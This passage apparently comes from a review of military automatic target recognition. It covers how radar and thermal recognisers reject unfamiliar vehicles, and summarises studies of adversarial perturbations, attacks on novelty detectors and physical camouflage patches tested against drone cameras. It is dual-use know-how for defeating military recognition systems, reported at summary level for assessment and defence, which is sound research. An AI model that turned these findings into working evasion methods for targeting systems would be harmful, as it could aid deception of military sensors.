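The best published scores on MSTAR make the problem look almost solved. In *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a network over many rounds, each time treating a few randomly chosen known types as unknown and penalising the network for giving those vehicles a known label. They used the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as known types and held out the other seven. The network accepted 99.7 per cent of the known vehicles and 0.4 per cent of the unknown ones, with a recognition accuracy of 99.4 per cent.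 OpenMax, an older method that estimates the chance that an input is unknown from its distance to the known classes, accepted 75 per cent and 21 per cent respectively.

These figures are for standard conditions. In another test, with six known types, the network accepted 0.4 per cent of unknown vehicles, but 8 per cent when the viewing angle changed. Cutting the training data to a fifth had a similar effect.

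Xiao and colleagues used the reverse split, training on seven known types and holding out the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. For each known type, their network learns a reference point that represents everything else, and training pushes images of the known type away from it. This leaves a bounded region in the middle for unknowns. They also designed the network's first layer to match how radar echoes scatter from a vehicle's parts. Overall accuracy, counting correct rejections, was 89 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for an ordinary network and 87 per cent for the method of Safaei and colleagues.

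The test with seven unknown types produced a better score than the test with three, even though it is 32 per cent open by Scheirer and colleagues' formula and the other is only 9 per cent open. The two papers used different methods, so this proves little, but it suggests that the number of unknown classes may be a poor guide to difficulty.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the network design and detectors the same and changing which vehicles were left out of training. They first trained on the 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70, and held out the D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131 and ZSU-23-4. Detection by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.91. When they swapped the two groups, the AUROC fell to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

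At the preset threshold, the detector rejected 80 per cent of the unknown vehicles with the first split and 9 per cent with the second. Its accuracy on known vehicles was about 85 per cent with both splits, so testing only on known vehicles would not have revealed the problem. Lee and Kim's own method, which compares an image's features with those of individual training images from each class, raised the AUROC on the harder split from 0.45 to 0.63. No method they tried did better than 0.66.

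It is unclear why the swap matters so much. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its known classes, which suggests one possible explanation. The first group contains three wheeled armoured vehicles that look much alike, so the network may have had to learn fine detail that also helps distinguish them from targets left out of training. It may be able to separate a bulldozer, a truck and an anti-aircraft gun using cruder features.

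The same experiments also show that a detector with a good AUROC can perform poorly in use. With the first split and all the training images, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.93. But when Lee and Kim set each class's threshold at the most extreme value among its training images, the detector rejected only 9 per cent of unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the training images, the AUROC was still 0.85, but the detector rejected every unknown vehicle and handled only 2 per cent of the known ones correctly. Lee and Kim note that the best threshold depends on the number and type of unknowns, which nobody on a battlefield knows in advance.

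Lee and Kim tried three of the 252 ways to withhold five of ten target types from training, and Safaei and colleagues tried three of a possible 56. A published average over so few splits may differ considerably from the average over all of them, and even more from the result for the worst split. The number of test images can also give a false sense of precision. All 274 test images of the ZSU-23-4 in the study by Xiao and colleagues show the same vehicle, so they provide good evidence about that vehicle from many directions but much less about ZSU-23-4s in general.

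### From close relatives to random noise

Researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory have tested how rejection varies with how unusual the unknown object is. They started with outlier exposure, which trains a network on unfamiliar images as well as known ones. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) developed a tougher version called adversarial outlier exposure. It alters each unfamiliar image with an adversarial perturbation, then trains the network to spread its confidence for the altered image evenly across the labels, or 10 per cent each if there are ten. The network continues to train on the known vehicles at the same time.

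Hein and colleagues had used similar worst-case training with random noise. "Adversarial" here describes how the engineers prepare the training images, not an opponent at test time. On SAMPLE, the method nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline in key settings and did particularly well when all the training images were simulated.

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, later graded the unknowns from similar to absurd. A network first learned general radar features from about 100,000 unlabelled images, 90 per cent of them of ships and none of them of MSTAR vehicles. Inkawhich then trained a small classifier on up to 25 labelled images of each of seven MSTAR types, with the other three types held out. The choice of types changed at random over 250 runs. One version of the classifier had ordinary training, and the other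 also had plain outlier exposure, with the ship-dominated collection serving as the outliers. The unknowns included the three held-out types, simulated vehicles, handwritten digits and random noise. With 25 images per type, the AUROC figures were:

| Unknown input | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.53 | 0.87 |
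| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| Random noise | 0.21 | 0.995 |

The ordinary classifier did worst on the inputs a person would find easiest to reject. In about four comparisons out of five, it scored random noise as more familiar than a real vehicle of a known type. Inkawhich called this surprising and left it for later work. Outlier exposure almost eliminated the problem, even though digits and noise look nothing like ships.

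Outlier exposure added only two points for the held-out vehicles, which are the closest thing in these tests to a new tank. More labelled images of the known types helped far more. With one labelled image of each type, the AUROC for held-out vehicles was 0.56, barely better than guessing, and it rose steadily as Inkawhich added images. The scores for noise and digits hardly changed, so a developer who tests a detector only on such inputs could conclude that it works when it still can't tell one armoured vehicle from another.

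Both versions recognised targets fairly well given how few examples they were trained on. In a separate test on all ten types, with 25 training examples of each, they labelled 91 and 89 per cent of images correctly. With four types at a viewing angle of 30 degrees, accuracy was 82 per cent with ordinary training and 81 per cent with outlier exposure.

Knowing that an image is unlike the training data also doesn't tell an operator whether its label is wrong. Rainey and colleagues, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained 50 networks on simulated SAMPLE images with added noise and examined four closely. Their detector measured the distance from each image's features to the nearest training example, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of images like those in training. It correctly flagged every photograph of a household-sized object and every image of random noise. But it also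 flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the simulated images without added noise, even though these showed vehicles the networks had been trained to recognise and mostly labelled correctly.

The detector flagged 82 to 96 per cent of real images taken from 30 degrees, while the networks' accuracy on those images ranged from 26 to 81 per cent. The network with the most flags was also the most accurate. The images showed known vehicles from an unfamiliar angle, and by the usual standard a novelty detector should let them through. A crew that referred every flagged image to a person would spend much of its time confirming correct labels, while discarding the images would mean losing real targets.

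### Ships and aircraft

Tests on ships gave similar results to the MSTAR swap. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of six existing image models, withholding cargo ships, fishing vessels and tankers from training in turn. They did this with two sets of satellite radar images, with resolutions of about 1.5 metres and about 20 metres. In each case they compared four novelty scores, including softmax confidence and distance from the known classes.

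The best AUROC for unknown tankers was 0.88 in the sharper images and 0.58 in the coarser ones. But for fishing vessels it rose from 0.66 in the sharper images to 0.84 in the coarser ones, and for cargo ships it never exceeded 0.63. Each of these figures is the best of 24 combinations of model and score, so an engineer who had to choose a combination before seeing the unknown ship would probably do worse. One popular measure, based on how much the classifier's answers vary when it is rerun with random parts switched off, stayed close to guessing throughout.

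High accuracy on the known ships did not predict good rejection of the unknown ones. With cargo ships withheld from the sharper set, the strongest model averaged 93 per cent accuracy across the two known types, but the best AUROC was only 0.63. With tankers withheld, average accuracy was 70 per cent and the AUROC was 0.88. Xiao and colleagues had concluded the opposite from their MSTAR results, where methods that did better on known vehicles also rejected unknown ones better. Both findings can be right, because Xiao and colleagues compared methods on given sets of known types, whereas the ship study changed which type was missing. A better classifier may well improve rejection of a given unknown type, but its accuracy on known types doesn't show how hard a different unknown type will be to reject.

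Awais and colleagues also trained models on the coarser images and tested them on the sharper ones, with no new types of ship in the test. One model scored 64 per cent overall, but it labelled 99.8 per cent of cargo ships correctly and none of the tankers or fishing vessels. It had in effect called everything a cargo ship, and cargo ships made up 64 per cent of the test.

All these studies give the classifier an image that already contains a target. *OSAD* (Xiao, Li and Wang, 2024) also required the system to find the targets. It used 57 large satellite radar images containing eight types of aircraft, trained on five types, and added up to three unknown types to the test. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept a mean average precision (mAP) of about 95 per cent on the known types but scored zero on the unknown ones. It scored zero partly by definition, because an ordinary detector has no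 "unknown" label. But it also labelled unknown aircraft as known types 108 times in the test with three unknown types.

Their own system searches for candidates differently. An ordinary detector learns to propose regions that resemble its known classes, so it may treat an unfamiliar aircraft as background. The new system learns to estimate how well a box fits an object, whatever the object is, and then marks a candidate as unknown if its features lie far from those of every known type. This cut the number of unknown aircraft mislabelled as known types from 108 to 64, with no loss of accuracy on the known types. Average precision on the unknown aircraft reached 18 per cent, the best of the six methods tested. Average precision and AUROC measure different things, so this result can't be compared directly with the MSTAR scores. Still, it suggests that unfamiliar objects are much harder to detect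 in a wide scene than in the middle of a crop.

### The ground behind the vehicle

The networks in these tests may also have learned to recognise the background. The MSTAR vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the grass, which affect its radar echo, differed from one type of vehicle to another. Earlier researchers had found that networks could identify the vehicle type better than chance from patches of background with no vehicle in them.

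Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much this matters. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and calculated each region's Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds to the score for the correct label across every order in which the regions could be added. Suppose there were only two regions, and the vehicle alone scored 6, the ground alone 2, and both together 10. The ground adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, an average of 3. The vehicle adds 6 or 8, an average of 7, so the ground's share is 30 per cent.

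Across eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 per cent, the ground's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. In four of them, it was larger than the vehicle's share. In one small network, the vehicle region counted against the correct label for four of the ten types.

Ordinary testing doesn't expose this because the contrast between vehicle and ground differs between vehicle types in almost the same way in the training and test sets, so a network that relies on it still gets the right answer. When the researchers randomised this contrast, the ground's contribution fell, but large networks kept using the texture of the grass. The exact percentages depend on what replaces a removed region, which here was faint random noise. The finding that every network used the ground to some extent is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

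The study covered only known vehicles, but it raises a problem for rejection tests. A withheld MSTAR vehicle appears on its own patch of ground, and a detector may be reacting partly to that ground. Inkawhich's results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Simulated vehicles were easier to reject on roads than on grass, and the known vehicles stood on grass. If the ground does contribute to rejection, a detector with a good MSTAR score might accept an unknown vehicle in a familiar field and reject a known one on a road.

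## Laboratory tests in which an opponent chooses the input

An opponent, unlike the researchers who withheld vehicles from MSTAR, would choose the input to deceive the system, and would be more likely to succeed after learning what was in the training data. In Breaking Defense's news report *Big Bad Data*, Brian Sadler, a senior scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, said, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." He explained that someone who has the dataset can work out where a model trained on it is likely to have blind spots.

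Researchers have mostly tested adversarial perturbations, and much less often objects chosen because the training data lacked them. Their experiments are good evidence of how badly an informed attacker can make a model perform, but only indirect evidence of what an opponent could do with an unusual vehicle.

### How training data becomes known

Breaking Defense reported that many datasets of labelled images circulate widely because good data is so hard to get, which gives an opponent a head start. Todd Myers, automation lead at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that even Google didn't have enough labelled training data. Deborah Frincke, research director of the National Security Agency, warned that a smart adversary with its own AI and computing power was probably scrutinising American work. Her agency borrowed algorithms from universities and industry but found data harder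 to share. Neither official described a case in which an opponent had exploited a known dataset, so their remarks show only that they were worried.

Some target-recognition data is public, including the MSTAR radar images and the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database, whose visible and thermal videos show seven military vehicles and two civilian ones. Armed forces don't say whether any system in service was trained on either collection, and a secret collection could cover many more vehicles.

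An opponent can also infer part of a model's design. Zhang and colleagues noted in a 2022 study for RAND that researchers tend to settle on similar designs for a given task. Anyone who learned that the Pentagon had an image-recognition system could be fairly sure that it used a convolutional neural network, the usual type at the time, but would still not know many of the other design choices.

A complete copy of the model is harder to get. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch institute TNO, lists insiders at partner organisations, theft over computer networks and captured hardware as possible routes. The researchers thought such an attack unlikely to succeed because military systems have several layers of security.

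### What the knowledge is worth

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels. The network labelled 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

The researchers then attacked the network using 10,000 images it had not been trained on, simulating attackers with five levels of knowledge about it. An attacker without access to the model had to train a substitute and hope that an attack designed on it would also work on the original. An attacker who didn't know how the network's layers were arranged had to guess, and the researchers made sure that the guess was wrong.

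| What the attacker had | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Accuracy left (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 65 | 8 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10 |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| Neither | 55 | 18 |

The attacker with neither the data nor the architecture did 85 per cent as much damage as the attacker with everything. Having the training data added two points when the architecture was unknown and five when it was known. Chance differences between training runs could explain some of these small gaps.

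Even the least informed attacker knew a lot. Zhang and colleagues seem to have drawn that attacker's "own" images from the same collection, and they suggest that CIFAR-10 is so homogeneous that the substitute closely resembled the target. The experiment therefore tested the value of having the exact training images more than the value of knowing what kinds of things they showed. When they heavily blurred the substitute's training images to imitate an attacker with a different camera, the target kept 20 per cent accuracy instead of 18. The experiment gives little evidence about a real opponent, who might have photographs of vehicles taken from other angles, in another season and with another sensor.

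Zhang and colleagues call the advantage from such details minor and expect it to vary by case. They still advise the Pentagon to protect model parameters and training data first, to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy against its benefits, and to repeat the test on its own production models.

The experiment bears only indirectly on training gaps, because the two kinds of attacker use the training data differently. An attacker who perturbs inputs uses it to build a better substitute model, while one who exploits a gap uses it to find which vehicles and conditions are missing. The second use might help the attacker by far more or far less than two points, and a test of perturbations on tiny photographs doesn't show which.

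Evidence from computer security suggests that resisting perturbations and recognising new threats are different abilities. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested four models that look for malicious network traffic. The researchers made small changes to known attacks and, separately, withheld whole families of attack from training. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the models caught far more of the altered attacks than of the unseen families, with a gap of 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. Network traffic is very different from thermal video, but a recogniser that does well in a perturbation test could likewise be poor at recognising a new vehicle.

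### When an attack transfers

Keeping the training data secret may not protect a model from perturbations. Inkawhich (2021), in *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, found that an attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the target's training distribution. The experiments included substitute models that shared no labels with the target, such as one trained on ImageNet and used against a model that recognises photographs of places. Inkawhich concluded that attackers without access to a model are much more powerful than researchers had believed, and can reliably make it give a label they choose.

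Van Lier and colleagues got a more mixed result with military vehicles. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used object detector from 2018, on the public ATR videos and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The attacker added the same faint pattern to every video frame. When the researchers prepared this pattern at one distance and tested it at seven others, from 1,000 to 4,500 metres, mean average precision (mAP) in daytime thermal video fell from 55 to 7 per cent. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

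The researchers prepared the pattern on a BMP-2 and a civilian SUV, but it also worked on the other seven vehicle types, including a T-72 and a pickup truck. It reduced mAP by an average of 97 per cent in daytime thermal video, 87 per cent in night-time thermal video and 75 per cent in visible light.

Changing the sensor or the time of day weakened the effect considerably. A pattern prepared on daytime thermal video cut mAP by 39 per cent at night and by 29 per cent in visible light. A pattern prepared on visible-light video cut it by only 7 per cent in daytime thermal video and 2 per cent at night. The researchers had trained a separate detector with the same architecture for each kind of video, so the attack apparently had to transfer to a new model as well as to new images.

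An attack can also fail when the target's architecture differs from that of the program it was prepared on. *RAID* (2025) tested seven programs that detect AI-generated images and found that attacks transferred mainly between programs with related architectures. Every attack prepared on a single program had a success rate of 7.5 per cent or less against at least one of the others.

These results are compatible because the tests differed. RAND's uninformed attacker had a similar kind of network and similar images, while van Lier and colleagues changed the images and *RAID* changed the architecture. Inkawhich designed attacks to transfer, but the TNO team did not. An opponent who doesn't know which sensor or model is in use may succeed by luck, but could not know beforehand whether the attack would work.

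An attacker who can query a system has less need to guess. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial service that screens images for objectionable content, and they could see only its answers. Starting with 30 harmless images, they got the service to label every one as objectionable, using about 3,000 queries on average. An enemy's targeting system doesn't normally answer queries, though a captured one might.

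### Novelty detectors under attack

An attacker can try to make a novelty detector accept an unfamiliar object or reject a familiar one. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both errors with road signs. The system mistakes a mailbox for a stop sign, or it rejects a real stop sign and takes no action. In targeting, the first error would report a decoy as a tank. The second would leave a real tank out of the report if the system ignores whatever it rejects.

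Three studies between 2019 and 2022 tested detectors against attackers who had full access to them. Each study capped how far the attacker could change any pixel, so that a person would still see the same object. The caps ranged from 1 to 16 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. An attacker without full access, working from a guess about the training data, would probably achieve less.

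Sehwag and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and set thresholds to accept 95 per cent of it. ODIN, a detector based on adjusted softmax confidence, caught at least 78 per cent of the images in each unaltered unfamiliar set. With changes of up to 16 levels, it missed between 97 and 99.8 per cent of images from four of the five sets. It missed only 4 per cent of the fifth set, random noise, but on a different network it missed almost all the altered noise too. A second detector, based on a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on synthetic outliers, missed at most 47.5 per cent. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that this network gave their attack too little information, in which case a better attack might succeed more often.

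In one comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 0.53 on unaltered unfamiliar images, 0.99 on familiar images and 1.00 on altered unfamiliar ones. They considered unaltered images severely limited for an attacker, because detectors can easily reject low-confidence inputs and the attacker can't control which label the classifier picks. That conclusion may not hold for unfamiliar classes that closely resemble known ones. The aircraft classifier that Chen, Xiao and Fang tested in 2026 accepted with high confidence some aircraft types withheld from training, without any perturbation.

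Training a network to resist altered familiar images did not protect it from altered unfamiliar ones. In one such network, attacks produced the attacker's chosen label 23 per cent of the time when they started from familiar images and 88 per cent when they started from random noise. Sehwag and colleagues therefore added an "unfamiliar" label and also trained the network on altered versions of 5,000 unfamiliar photographs. With photographs from ImageNet, this cut the success of ImageNet-based attacks from 45 to 7 per cent. Training on a different collection cut it only to 16 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered familiar images fell by at most one percentage point when the network was trained on one collection of unfamiliar photographs, and by 3.1 points when it was trained on four. The researchers left protection against every kind of unfamiliar input as an open problem.

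Chen and colleagues let the attacker alter both familiar and unfamiliar images, but by no more than one level per pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best older method they tried combined ODIN with outlier exposure. Under attack, the share of unfamiliar images it missed rose from 4 to 99 per cent, and its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.34.

Their remedy, ALOE, trains the network on altered versions of both familiar images and outliers. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues later used a similar method, adversarial outlier exposure, on radar images. Combined with ODIN, ALOE had an AUROC of 0.93 under attack but still missed 42 per cent of unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the AUROC under attack was only 0.67 and the detector missed 88 per cent.

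The same defence was almost perfect on traffic signs, with an AUROC of 0.99 under attack. But the unfamiliar images in that test were mostly photographs of scenes, textures and everyday objects, which look nothing like traffic signs. A military recogniser has to tell one armoured vehicle from another, so its task is probably closer to the harder tests.

Chen and colleagues also tested novelty detectors on images with perturbations aimed only at the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the detectors flagged at most 13 per cent of these images, at thresholds that would reject 5 per cent of unaltered ones. The researchers consider this correct, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, but it leaves novelty detectors offering little protection against such perturbations.

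Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that several published defences looked strong only because their designers had tested them with very small changes or weak attacks. One defence had an AUROC of 0.81 when the attack targeted its classifier, but 0.54 when the attack targeted the novelty detector itself. The researchers retested a range of methods with changes of up to eight levels, averaging the results over eight unfamiliar datasets. These are some of the AUROC figures with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

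| Detector | No changes | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Vision transformer with softmax confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| ALOE with softmax confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD, the new defence | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

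The vision transformer, a large modern image model, gave the best detector on unaltered images and the worst when the attacker altered both familiar and unfamiliar images. An AUROC of zero means that every altered unfamiliar image scored as more familiar than every altered familiar one. Suppose that familiar images have a strangeness score of 0.2 and unfamiliar ones score 0.8. An attacker who can move any score by 0.4 can raise the familiar images to 0.6 and lower the unfamiliar ones to 0.4, which reverses their order.

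If the attacker alters only the unfamiliar images, those images score 0.4 and the familiar ones score 0.2, so the AUROC is still a perfect 1. But a detector with its threshold fixed at 0.5 would now accept all the unfamiliar images. In such a case, the AUROC understates the damage to a system already in service.

Every earlier method in the study scored below 0.5, worse than guessing, when the attacker altered both kinds of image. Some of them, like ALOE itself, stayed above 0.5 when the attacker altered only one kind. An opponent in war would gain from altering either kind, but might want to alter both, since its own tanks are the familiar objects and its decoys may be the unfamiliar ones.

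The new defence, ATD, uses a second network to generate features that imitate those of familiar images, and trains the detector to tell the two apart. It also trains the detector on altered versions of real familiar and unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.55, barely better than guessing, under the strongest attack.

ATD held up much better against attacks prepared on other models. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.87 and 0.93 even when the attacker altered both kinds of image. The test used a simple attack because such attacks tend to transfer well. RAND's experiment also used a simple attack, but an attacker without access to the model kept most of the advantage. One likely reason for the difference is that RAND's network, unlike ATD, was not trained against perturbations.

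### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences restore some of the detection performance lost to attacks. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on outliers generated to suit the familiar data. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.87 for unaltered images, 0.86 when the attacker had no access to the model, and about 0.70 under the strongest attacks. Under the strongest attack, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 depending on which class counted as familiar. The choice of known classes also mattered in the MSTAR tests.

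Older detectors look even weaker under current attacks. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested ten of them against a demanding set of attacks, and all ten had an AUROC below 0.30 on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten had been trained to resist attacks, and two of those did better on handwritten digits (0.77 and 0.66), which suggests that success on simple images is a poor guide to performance on more complicated ones.

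Large pretrained models have not removed the weakness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested detectors that look for defects in manufactured goods. An attack reduced their AUROC from more than 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34. A new defence, given four example images of normal goods, raised the scores under attack to 0.76, 0.62 and 0.59 on three datasets and lowered scores on unaltered images by at most about three percentage points. *Killing it with Zero-Shot* (2025) also found that pretrained features help, provided the models were pretrained to resist perturbations.

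In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) still describe leading detectors as "highly susceptible" to attack. They found that some detectors resist attempts to make images look familiar or attempts to make them look strange, but not both. Their method, ROSS, works with an existing model without retraining. It adds random noise to an image many times and records the median novelty score and how much the score varies. Scores for unfamiliar images tend to vary more, so the method gives extra credit to images whose scores are both high and stable.

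ROSS beat earlier methods by up to 0.40 in AUROC under attack. Noise settings that protect better against attack can make the detector worse on unaltered images. Stoica and colleagues tested resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the same small photographs that RAND used.

Researchers also disagree about how to report such results. Many papers give figures for one type of attack, while *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) averages results over five attacks and one condition with no attack. Such an average shows whether a defence works broadly, but an opponent would use whichever attack worked best.

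### What digital tests leave out

In all these tests on image detectors, the attacker changes an image after the camera has taken it. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that an opponent could put such changes directly into a remote sensor. Someone who had broken into the network that carries the images could make such changes there, but could also do more destructive things. They wrote that, as of 2022, all the successful attacks on MSTAR classifiers had been digital.

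Camera optics are one obstacle to using these attacks in the physical world. The pattern in the TNO test contains very fine detail, which van Lier and colleagues say a camera's lens might normally remove. That detail could also reveal the attack, because it makes image files larger and a trained operator may notice it. The researchers' videos included no rain or haze, and they didn't test newer detectors. They also note that the attack wouldn't work on systems without deep learning, such as those that only look for movement.

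The TNO test included vehicles at 1,000 and 4,500 metres, but the researchers laid the pattern over the whole frame, so it stayed equally sharp at both distances. A pattern on the vehicle itself would look smaller from farther away, and in RAND's drone trial printed patterns stopped working as the drone climbed. The opponent also can't control the sensor's viewing angle.

Most laboratory tests judge each image separately, while a real sensor may watch a vehicle for minutes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if an attack succeeded in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but those frames look much alike. If the attack instead succeeded or failed for a full second at a time, the average wait would be about 100 seconds, so repeated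 looks would still help the defender, but much less.

Published successes may also be unrepresentative. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but failed to reproduce others, and concluded that researchers had probably cherry-picked some published examples.

Other simplifications favour the defender. Most of the laboratory studies limit the attacker to changes that a person would hardly notice, whereas an army can repaint a vehicle, cover it or build a decoy. A person might recognise such a crude disguise, but only if the system refers the image for review.

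Blur and distance would probably affect an unfamiliar vehicle differently from a perturbation. They tend to weaken a perturbation because it depends on fine detail. An unusual hull or turret remains unusual at long range, but the sensor captures less of the information needed to tell it apart from familiar ones. Safaei and colleagues' system became worse at rejecting vehicles withheld from its training as the range grew in thermal images, even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

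## Physical trials against working sensors

Few researchers have published trials that used real objects to try to fool a recogniser through real sensors. According to DARPA's programme description *SABER*, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The public cases range from a filmed trial with a technical paper to a story one official told an author.

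### Printed patterns on vehicles

RAND ran the best-documented military trial. Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces using AI to search for a valuable enemy vehicle, and played out part of this scenario in the California desert with a Jeep Wrangler. A hired photographer followed the Jeep with a drone and recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*). The sun caused glare, the Jeep raised dust, and trees sometimes hid part of the vehicle.

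Some scenes contained printed patterns. An algorithm had computed each pattern to disrupt a particular detection model, with some allowance for changes in size and lighting. RAND's report covers three of these models, which were versions of Faster R-CNN. The researchers had trained one on satellite images, one on photographs of cars taken from aircraft, and one on drone images of a Humvee in the desert. They gave the attacker complete knowledge of each model.

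When the researchers digitally inserted the patterns into existing images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models. In the desert footage, the patterns had some effect at about 100 feet, and RAND's examples show two of the models marking the Jeep as two objects instead of one. The effect disappeared above roughly that height because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. With the same lens, a Jeep seen from 400 feet covers about a sixteenth as many pixels as one at 100 feet.

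RAND's two publications describe this outcome differently. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", while the report says the patterns did distract the models at low altitude. Both descriptions can be fair, because the patterns distracted the models without hiding the Jeep. An operator who sees two boxes on one Jeep still knows that something is there.

These results are hard to compare with those of the digital test. The researchers added the digital patterns to the same collections of images that the models had learned from, while the desert footage introduced new scenery as well as printed patterns, so either could explain part of the drop. The digital score also required boxes that fitted the vehicle closely, and the report gives no comparable score for the footage. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their evaluation was qualitative and that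 none of the models was state of the art.

The runs without patterns may be better evidence about training gaps. None of the three models had a "Jeep" class, and two had learned from images of towns and cities, not deserts. All three still located the Jeep in most frames, though the satellite-trained model often labelled it a building. A person reviewing every located object would have had a chance to correct that mistake, but a system that reported only vehicles would have left out the Jeep whenever it was labelled a building.

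Zhang and colleagues concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic research implies. They argued that a pattern large enough to work at surveillance distances would be too large for a moving vehicle, and that a printed pattern that works against a camera would not work against radar. Hartnett and colleagues limit their own conclusion to current models and attack methods.

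The 100-foot limit applies to one camera and one set of patterns. A longer lens would resolve the same patterns from higher up. RAND's scenario also involved surveillance, whereas an attack drone closes in on its target and gets a sharper view of any patterns on it.

RAND's other conclusion was that cheaper and more practical kinds of deception often work better than attacks computed from a model. Much of the evidence comes from tests on sound, not vehicles. A program that identifies speakers was right 82 per cent of the time on ordinary recordings of Mandarin. A sophisticated computed attack lowered this to 70 per cent, while three crude ways of degrading the recordings lowered it to 75, 56 and 32 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the crude methods, because the computed attack's inventors had designed it against programs that transcribe speech. When the researchers sent clips over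 a real radio link, static disrupted automatic transcription of both altered and unaltered clips.

RAND also simulated a simple countermeasure against radar. Adding bright reflections to radar images cut a detector's mAP from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining the detector brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues considered reflectors a poor tactic because bright spots attract attention. They don't report trying simple camouflage on the Jeep, so the trial itself doesn't show that it would have done better than the printed patterns.

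The report examined only hiding and left decoys for later work, so Zhang and colleagues' scepticism about hiding is weak evidence about spoofing. They did note that large numbers of decoys could overwhelm the people who review detections, though each exposed decoy would also give the defender a new training example.

In a Chinese trial reported in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a whole Peugeot 307 saloon in a computed pattern. They photographed it outdoors from many directions, at two distances on the ground and from a roof about two storeys up, then ran several mainstream detectors on the pictures. The pattern had a measurable effect, but a much weaker one than in digital tests.

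Di and colleagues attribute the loss partly to outdoor conditions and the robustness of the detectors. They had also computed the pattern for a different model of car, and adapting it to the Peugeot made it less effective. They believe this was the first quantitative test of a full covering on a real vehicle, since most earlier physical tests used scale models. Their cameras were much closer to the ground than RAND's drone usually was, which suggests that altitude isn't the only obstacle to making these attacks work in the physical world.

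*Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) limited computed changes to a vehicle to ones that would be easier to make in the real world. It tested them on three kinds of detector and found that more practical changes were less effective.

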